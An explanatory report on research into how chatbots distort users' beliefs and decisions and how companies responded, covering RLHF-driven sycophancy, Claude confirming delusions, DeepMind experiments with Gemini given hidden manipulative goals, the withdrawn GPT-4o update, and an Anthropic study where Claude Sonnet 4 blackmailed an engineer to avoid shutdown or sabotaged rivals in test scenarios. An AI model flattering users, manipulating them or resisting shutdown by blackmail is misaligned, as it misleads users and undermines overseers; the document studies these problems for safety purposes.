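The trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each of its five groups, or about 7,900 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two groups. Adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start could roughly halve that total, provided that people's loneliness scores are fairly stable.

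The researchers should avoid September and survey people again after six months. They could also ask a friend or relative of each participant how often they had been in touch, so that the result did not rest entirely on self-reports. People who refused to give up AI could still take part, but they would be randomly assigned only among the groups that keep it. The trial would then include some of the heavily attached users whom the Stanford study had to leave out.

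## How AI can distort a user's beliefs and decisions

A chatbot can leave a person with a false belief even if it doesn't make her lonelier. Suppose the woman with the dizzy spells has decided that her blood pressure tablets are to blame. She tells the chatbot this and asks it to confirm that halving them is sensible, rather than asking what could be causing the dizziness. A sycophantic model, one that agrees with or flatters its users at the expense of good advice, will say yes.

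### How training can reward agreement

Training on people's ratings can unintentionally make a model more sycophantic. If one answer to the woman's message agrees that she should halve the dose and another tells her to ring the pharmacist first, some raters will choose the first because it is nicer to read and they will never learn what happened to her.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an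 answer's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

The preference model learns from such choices to give each answer a score, *r*. In the usual method, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If 56% of raters choose the agreeable answer, the preference model learns to score it about 0.24 higher than the other one.

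Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out where this leads. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described here.) In the simplest case, every agreeable answer scores *d* higher than every answer that corrects the user, and the result is:

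new odds of agreeing = old odds × *e*^(*βd*)

Here *β* is how hard the training pushes for high scores. If the model originally agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time and *d* is 0.24, a *β* of 1 raises that to 24%, a *β* of 5 to about 45%, and a *β* of 10 to about 74%. The raters are split 56 to 44 in all three cases, so training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model.

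Training on human preferences doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. If raters prefer corrections, *d* is negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic. If the model was already sure of a fact and never agreed with users who denied it, training has almost no agreement to amplify. Real scores also vary from answer to answer, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can make strong training increase agreement. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the 2023 study, optimising answers against the preference model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

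Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually have a model imitate example replies, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. The researchers measured whether each copy gave up correct answers when a user objected, sided with users' opinions, and spared their feelings when giving advice. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

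This is good evidence that raters are not the only cause, but the researchers acknowledge a gap in it. Larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote many of the example replies, so the small models may have copied a tendency that the larger ones learned from raters.

Sycophancy is also hard to measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting how often a model changes its answer confuses how strongly a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model first held its answer. Later training mostly changes that initial firmness. Agreement is also often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found in three sets of ratings that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but that the differences were often largest where the user deserved agreement.

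The mechanism is sound, and Shapira and colleagues note that it fits accounts of models getting worse after developers gave too much weight to short-term approval, as with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But correcting only the ratings would probably leave a good deal of sycophancy in place.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Mrinank Sharma, who co-led the 2023 study, later took on a broader question. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, asked whether conversations with Claude leave people less in charge of what they believe, value and do. They call the harm situational disempowerment, and explain it with the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her decision in three ways:

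- **Reality distortion:** it leads her to believe that the land is degraded scrub, when endangered species live there.
- **Value judgement distortion:** she knows the facts, but the conversation presses her into the view that economic needs should come before the environment, which isn't what she really thinks.
- **Action distortion:** she knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but she is short of time and has the chatbot write her public comment, which doesn't reflect her position.

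The chatbot could equally push a supporter of the development the other way. By this definition, neither changing someone's mind nor losing a skill is a harm in itself. A sailor who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still gets where he wants to go. Deferring to others can also be reasonable, as when patients defer to doctors.

The definition depends on a person's real values, which researchers usually cannot see in a conversation. They therefore measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning how much opportunity a conversation creates for distortion. A doctor has a lot of this potential because she both controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. It becomes harm only if she fails to act in what the patient considers his best interests.

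For values and actions, a "severe" rating means that a user handed over a great deal of judgement, whether or not the outcome was bad. The scale for reality is stricter, because a severe rating there means that Claude confirmed a delusion or gave made-up information, which is a fault whatever the user did next.

### What the conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025 and analysed them with Clio. A small model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, which Claude Opus 4.5 rated from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. Anthropic gives the severe rates as roughly:

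- reality distortion: 1 in 1,300 conversations
- value judgement distortion: 1 in 2,100
- action distortion: 1 in 6,000.

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and fewer than 1% of those about software.

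In the reality cases, Claude tended to confirm what the user already suspected and rarely invented things. Some users described being followed or watched, and Claude treated ordinary technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then returned with bigger theories. Claude also claimed to know things it could not know, especially what other people were thinking.

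In the value cases, Claude mostly judged people. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the action cases, Claude typically wrote complete messages for people to send. Some romantic messages came with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

The researchers also looked for four conditions that might increase the risk. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. As each condition became more severe, the potential for distortion generally rose, and so did signs of actual harm. The method may explain part of this link, because the same model rated both the conditions and the potential for distortion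 from the same conversation, and a conversation that sounded alarming could score highly on everything.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had done something that Claude had drafted or advised and seemed to regret it. One group of users had sent messages to partners or relatives and then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual value distortion in this sample. They consider the figures a lower bound because a person whose values had shifted might not notice, and few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice.

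That may be right, but the figures could also be too high, because even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the count of a rare event. The researchers checked Claude's main ratings against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96%. That is respectable agreement on a subjective question, but 50 conversations are far too few to establish a very low error rate. If Claude wrongly gave a severe reality rating to seven in every thousand of the 110,233 conversations, about two-thirds of the severe reality cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

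Even so, the true numbers are unlikely to be trivial. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. The estimate assumes that the chatbot's users and behaviour resemble Claude's, but the researchers expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

### Why people approved of these conversations

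Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Users' ratings fell below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This would make sense if people can recognise a message they shouldn't have sent but not a false belief they still hold. A company that trained its model on these ratings could therefore teach it to confirm delusions, because the users who held them would approve.

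Another possible reading of the result is that people want to defer to the model, and for good reasons. An instruction may help a parent with a screaming toddler more than a discussion of her values would. In that case, the high rating would reflect good help, and a model that kept asking her to decide for herself would be worse.

The result may also depend on who gives feedback. A programmer might give it mainly when the code fails, while someone seeking reassurance might give it after being reassured. That would lower the average rating for ordinary conversations and make the flagged ones look popular by comparison. The researchers found the same pattern within every topic, so a difference between programming and personal advice can't explain it, but differences between the people who give feedback on the same topic still could.

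Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, but changes in who gives feedback also make this trend hard to interpret. There was a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rise continued over several months. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have reason to complain about them, so personal conversations will make up more of the feedback even if those conversations haven't changed. People may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

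The main weakness is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. An experiment could randomly give people either a verdict or help in thinking the question through, and ask them to rate it immediately and again a month later. If they really wanted to defer, they should still rate the verdict highly after a month. There is already some reason to doubt that a verdict would always be in their interests. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

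### What the preference model rewarded

Companies don't have to train directly on thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic's preference models are trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, so one might expect them to rule out the worst of these replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one of these models on 360 invented conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers.

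Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and another model judged which of them supported the distortion. The researchers then had the preference model choose the best answer from larger and larger batches. If it penalised disempowering answers, their share of the winners should have fallen as the batches grew, but it hardly changed. The preference model did not favour these answers as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably reject them.

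The published examples make this seem less alarming. In one, a user with a report due at 5pm hasn't eaten by 1pm, can't think clearly and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In one answer, the chatbot tells her to eat something, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it also tells her to eat and then return to the report, but adds that she knows her own body best and asks what sounds more doable. The judging model classified the first answer as disempowering, and the preference model scored it 0.84, against −0.14 for the second. Many people would also prefer the first answer.

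Sharma and colleagues admit that their judging model was noisy and sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether the answer included a phrase such as "but you know best". Part of the result therefore reflects tone. A more useful test would separate conversations in which a direct answer does no harm from those in which it confirms a user's belief that his family is spying on him, since a preference model ought to treat the two very differently.

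Reducing sycophancy would help most with the second sort. Anthropic calls this step "necessary but not sufficient", because users often asked for verdicts and scripts and accepted them with little resistance. Claude could give a user an honest, accurate opinion of her marriage and still be making a decision she should make herself.

### Experiments on deliberate manipulation

Researchers can't tell from logged conversations whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind, because users who ask whether they are being followed probably suspected it already. Google DeepMind tested this directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India). The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example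 by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion gives the person evidence they can examine.

In each country, separate studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. They might consider a national policy, divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

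- cards with written arguments that favoured one side
- a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side but instructions not to deceive people or make up information
- a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Participants could then act on their view by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or giving up some of their bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

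The AI had the most effect in finance. Compared with the cards, both AI conditions led more people to strengthen or reverse their view in the promoted direction, and more people to invest their bonus. On public policy, both AI conditions also changed more beliefs and led more people to sign petitions, but had no significant effect on donations.

The results for health were different. Gemini with manipulative instructions reversed more people's views than the cards did, but without those instructions it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view. Neither version significantly changed what people did. The health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safety training.

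Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India were more likely to commit to action on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested its model only on Americans discussing politics would therefore learn little about how the model might influence a patient in India.

Telling Gemini to use manipulative techniques changed what it wrote more than it changed how persuasive its replies were. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such technique when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not, but it was about equally persuasive in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest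 that a monitor that only counted manipulative phrases would be poor at detecting whether people were being swayed.

Much of the effect may have come from ordinary argument. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, which people can do for good reasons even when the AI has a hidden goal. They cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies was one of the main reasons the replies were persuasive.

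These studies show what Gemini can do when somebody instructs it to persuade, as a supplement company might with a chatbot on its website, or a political campaign might. They don't measure the effects of ordinary use, because both versions of Gemini had a hidden goal and no participants talked to a version without one. In the Claude conversations, there was usually no sign of anyone pushing the user towards a chosen conclusion. The user brought a suspicion or a question, and Claude went along with it.

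A chatbot instructed to promote the risky fund will therefore push every user towards it, while a sycophantic one will endorse a cautious investor's caution and a reckless investor's risk-taking. To prevent such instructions, a company could restrict what its business customers may tell the model to do, but that would not address sycophancy, which comes from the model's own tendencies and what its users ask for.

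### From one user to a whole society

Some researchers worry about AI influencing millions of decisions at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests reasonably well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people. Companies need workers, workers spend their wages, and governments need taxpayers and officials.

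If AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain from replacing workers can use their profits to influence politics and culture. In the mildest version, people remain rich but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worst version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

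Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on *Who's in Charge?*, which proposes a link between the two kinds of disempowerment. People will probably compete with people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. Suppose that campaigners who let a chatbot write their public comments to a council produce ten times as many as those who write their own. If the chatbot's comments don't quite express what the campaigners believe, most of the comments the council receives will unintentionally alter their senders' views.

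The evidence for this chain is much stronger at the start than at the end:

- **People hand personal judgements to a chatbot.** The Claude study supports this, though its rates are rough.
- **They act on the results in ways they regret.** There are signs of this in a small number of conversations, but nobody has followed the users to find out.
- **AI changes the views that people express.** Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model expressed different opinions in their texts, and other studies in which AI made people's writing more alike.
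- **People who hand over more judgement outcompete those who don't.** The software firm that doubled its output while people reviewed a smaller share of the code shows that the pressure exists. It doesn't show that the resulting work reflected anyone's values less well, or that the firm beat its rivals.
- **Institutions stop responding to people, and people can't reverse it.** This is an argument about the future. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century.

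The argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind share the assumption that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Much also depends on whether governments would respond while voters still had power over them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make that difficult, but past governments have taxed and regulated industries that were richer than their critics.

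Evidence about individual users can't settle the question, because the two kinds of disempowerment can occur separately. An accountant who loses her job to an AI system may understand what has happened and know what she wants, yet have less influence than before. Low rates of distortion in conversations with Claude wouldn't rule out this kind of loss. A chatbot could also mislead thousands of people about their marriages without weakening any institution.

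Researchers could test whether distortions in what individuals write with AI reach public decisions. A council consulting residents about a forest, for example, could ask which comments people had written with AI, then interview a random sample of all the writers a few weeks later about what they actually thought. If the comments written with AI matched their writers' views less closely, and councillors gave them as much weight as the rest, that would be direct evidence of individual distortions reaching a public decision.

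## How findings change models, products and release decisions

A company can respond to a finding about users by rewriting its rules for how a model should behave, changing the training data, adding a test before release, building a feature, or setting a threshold that can hold a release back. Outsiders can seldom see which finding caused which change. A link is documented if the company has said that a finding or incident led to the change, though there is usually only the company's word for it. Otherwise, the link can only be inferred when the timing and subject fit.

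### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one model update in unusual detail because it went wrong. The company rolled out the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

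The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest correction scores 0.3 higher than an agreeable answer on the main signal, and the agreeable answer scores 0.5 higher on each of two new signals. If the developer adds one new signal at 20% of the total weight, the correction still scores higher overall, by 0.14 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If the developer adds both at 20% each, the agreeable answer scores higher by 0.02 (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3). Testing each change separately would reveal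 nothing wrong, and intensive training can turn even a slight advantage into a strong tendency to give agreeable answers.

In OpenAI's usual checks before release, the offline evaluations, which score a model on stored questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that the update had been trained to win, so they were very unlikely to reveal that the model was winning approval in the wrong way.

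OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so nobody had a number to weigh against the good results. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and the way models mirror their users, but that work had not become part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues had published their evidence on human ratings 18 months earlier.

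OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well, and later said this "was the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem clearly in its monitoring. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair.

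OpenAI then promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- let problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the A/B results are good
- give more weight to its testers' impressions
- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

This is the clearest documented case of a pre-release test that came from evidence about users, though the evidence was an incident rather than a study. The promise about testers' impressions may be the hardest to keep, since a manager will again have to delay a popular model because a colleague is uneasy about it. OpenAI gave no rule for how much unease justifies a delay.

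### Conversations about psychosis, suicide and attachment

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a larger set of changes. They covered signs of psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each subject, the company wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing what such conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't reply. It used the guides to train and grade the model.

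In one documented case, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI train its models. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians that OpenAI had built. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models, and some advised on the approach.

OpenAI got the results by estimating how often replies in real use broke its guides, having clinicians compare the new model's replies with those of older models, and automatically scoring the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject.

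| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies on hard cases (clinicians) | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated score on hard cases, previous GPT-5 to new | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

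The shares of users are small, but OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users earlier that month, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people. The company warns that the estimates may change materially, partly because false alarms distort counts of events this rare. The groups also overlap, since one person may show signs of more than one problem.

The falls in undesired replies are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A fall of 65% could mean that failures went from 10% of these conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. On psychosis and mania, the automated scores imply that failures dropped from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%, while clinicians found a fall of 39%. This gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated scores are relative to an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians'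 figure is probably the better single measure of the improvement, because they could disagree with OpenAI's guides.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other. Pairs of them reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies, whereas two people tossing coins would agree on half. Some of the disagreement reflects uncertainty about what makes a reply good. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user says he would rather talk to an AI like ChatGPT than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to the good things people give him, not to replace them, and asks why talking to it feels easier. One clinician might find that question useful, while another might object that it keeps him talking to the chatbot.

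OpenAI did most of the measuring itself, using clinicians it had recruited to judge more than 1,800 replies. All the measurements were of replies, and nobody followed up with users to find out whether, for example, a man who believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts went to see a doctor.

OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to state more explicitly that the model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely to possible delusions or mania, and detect indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI described these as longstanding goals. It said its guide on emotional reliance built on earlier work, which probably includes the study by Phang and colleagues. It did not name a finding behind each new rule, so the link from the research to the rules is partly inferred.

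Research was not the only pressure on OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also said before the October announcement that it was working on emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy. A lawsuit can persuade a company to act on what its researchers have been saying for months, and the public record doesn't show how much the lawsuit and the research each contributed.

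The most lasting change may be to release testing. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. In April, emotional reliance had been a research subject but had played no part in the decision to launch. OpenAI's notes on its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 still list mental health among the safety evaluations, so the company has kept at least that part of its promise over several generations of models.

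OpenAI later introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, such as hints of suicide spread across many messages. In its internal tests, everyday replies were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference between them. After the events of April 2025, this is reassuring because it suggests that the company can add a safeguard without making the product less popular. The tests don't show how the summaries affect the people they are meant for, who are a tiny fraction of users. The summaries also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they leave out slower problems such as a user gradually losing touch with family.

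### Whether training carries over to new cases

OpenAI trained its model on sensitive conversations and then tested it on the same kind of conversation. A model can do well on such a test by learning to handle that type of case, without getting better at cases that nobody thought to include.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, examines this problem in a different setting, where Claude acts as an agent in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Other scenarios tempt it to sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions like these in 22% of runs.

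The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values before declining, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. A much larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

Training on cases that resembled the blackmail test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. The training also made this wider problem harder to notice, because the developer could no longer detect it from the test score.

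The researchers had more success with conversations they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. These were quite unlike the test, in which Claude faces the dilemma itself and can use software tools. Training on them still matched the best result from the lookalike cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

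In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and invented stories of AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents about different rules. Written rules can therefore serve both as a standard that staff use to judge a model and as material that it learns from. Because a model can learn from the rules, researchers on user wellbeing have a practical reason to explain in them *why* a chatbot shouldn't confirm a delusion, as well as to collect examples of it declining to.

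Kutasov and colleagues did not study lonely or deluded users. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and admit that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, so applying their results to OpenAI's October update is an inference. Still, the doubt they raise is reasonable. A model that has learned to reassure a frightened man about aircraft may not detect a problem when a calm man asks for help logging the radio signals from his neighbour's flat. OpenAI separately tested long conversations about self-harm and reported over 95% reliability, but self-harm was one of the subjects it had trained the model to handle. A stricter test would leave an entire kind of delusion out of the training and check how the model handles it.

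More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved from a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason for this shift is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so staff who read only a model's outputs may miss more.

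Lindsey's view is compatible with the May results. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training affects a model's behaviour well beyond the cases it covers, but that the most natural method, showing the model the right answers in cases it got wrong, may not. Companies under pressure after an incident are likely to try that method first.

### A dashboard for one's own use

Some findings lead to a product feature without changing the model. On 9 July 2026 Anthropic released a test version of a dashboard that summarises how a person has used Claude over the past one, three, six or twelve months. Anthropic traced the idea to its interviews with users in *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). Those users often wanted to know how much to use AI and which tasks to leave to a person. Anthropic did not say which interviews it meant or how many people had raised the subject.

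The dashboard shows the main topics a user discusses with Claude, when she uses it and for what kinds of task. It describes how she tends to work with Claude, for instance that she often rewrites its email drafts in her own words. It sometimes displays a question, such as what she would like to keep doing herself even if Claude could do it faster. She can set quiet hours or a reminder to take a break, and can dismiss both when they appear.

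Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compared the tool to the screen-time reports on phones and pointed out that chatbots raise the same questions about healthy use as social media but involve more intimate data. Anthropic consulted specialists at the MIT Media Lab, Boston Children's Hospital and the Family Online Safety Institute on how to treat sensitive subjects. The tool's summary can describe users' conversations about these subjects only in general terms, and it excludes any conversation connected to a health tool. If the woman with the blood pressure tablets had linked her medical records to Claude, the summary would leave out the habit she might most want to examine.

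Anthropic reported no measured effect of its dashboard. Its later survey found that people who felt in control of their AI use also rated their lives more highly, but this doesn't show that a dashboard gives anyone control. People have to open the settings and ask for a report, so those who use the dashboard will probably be people who already think about their habits. The company could learn more by offering it prominently to a random half of its users and surveying both halves six months later. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions, part of its October 2025 changes, reach people who never asked for them, which should make their effect easier to test.

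### A threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind has connected research on users to the decision to release a model. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. On 22 September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the addition put the company's research on manipulation into practice. OpenAI, by contrast, had decided that April to handle persuasion outside its equivalent framework.

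Google's research is a documented cause of the new threshold, but perhaps not the only one. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which Google signed. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. The threshold followed two months later, which suggests that regulation also contributed, though this is an inference from the timing.

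Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff run early-warning tests. An alert threshold somewhat below the critical level is meant to give them time to prepare. If a model reaches the critical level, the company has to add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is now acceptable. An internal body must agree before the company releases the model to the public.

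When Google DeepMind introduced the threshold, it told Axios that it had developed new evaluations to go with it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes their use on a release that November. In the test, which resembled Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, 610 people in the UK either talked to a model given manipulative instructions or read cards with common arguments.

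Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures. It used manipulative language more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate, but it was not significantly more effective. The results did not come near the alert threshold, and the company judged the model acceptable to release. King (2026) confirms in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that this test is based on methods from the company's nine studies of manipulation, and adds that results from a controlled setting don't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

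Experiments on people can inform a release decision in this way, but so far the process has cleared a model, so it doesn't show whether the company would hold back a profitable one. Google DeepMind did not say in the report how large an effect would trigger the alert, so outsiders can't judge how close the model came. With 610 people, the study could also miss a modest difference between two models, and several modest increases in a row could matter.

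Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) still describes its manipulation level as exploratory and says it may change substantially. It allows staff assessing the remaining risk to consider whether rivals have already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This has some logic, since holding back one of several similar models protects fewer people, but it also means that the least careful company can weaken everyone else's reason to wait. The April version added lower warning levels for weapons and for misaligned models but not for manipulation, so there is no warning level between an ordinary model and one that could cause severe harm through manipulation.

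This threshold concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others. The GPT-4o update would probably have fallen far below it, because nobody had instructed the model to change anyone's beliefs.

### What the law requires

Almost everything described so far was voluntary. No law required OpenAI to test for sycophancy or publish its estimates of distress among users, or required Anthropic to build a dashboard. The law does set some minimum duties that apply when people use the product.

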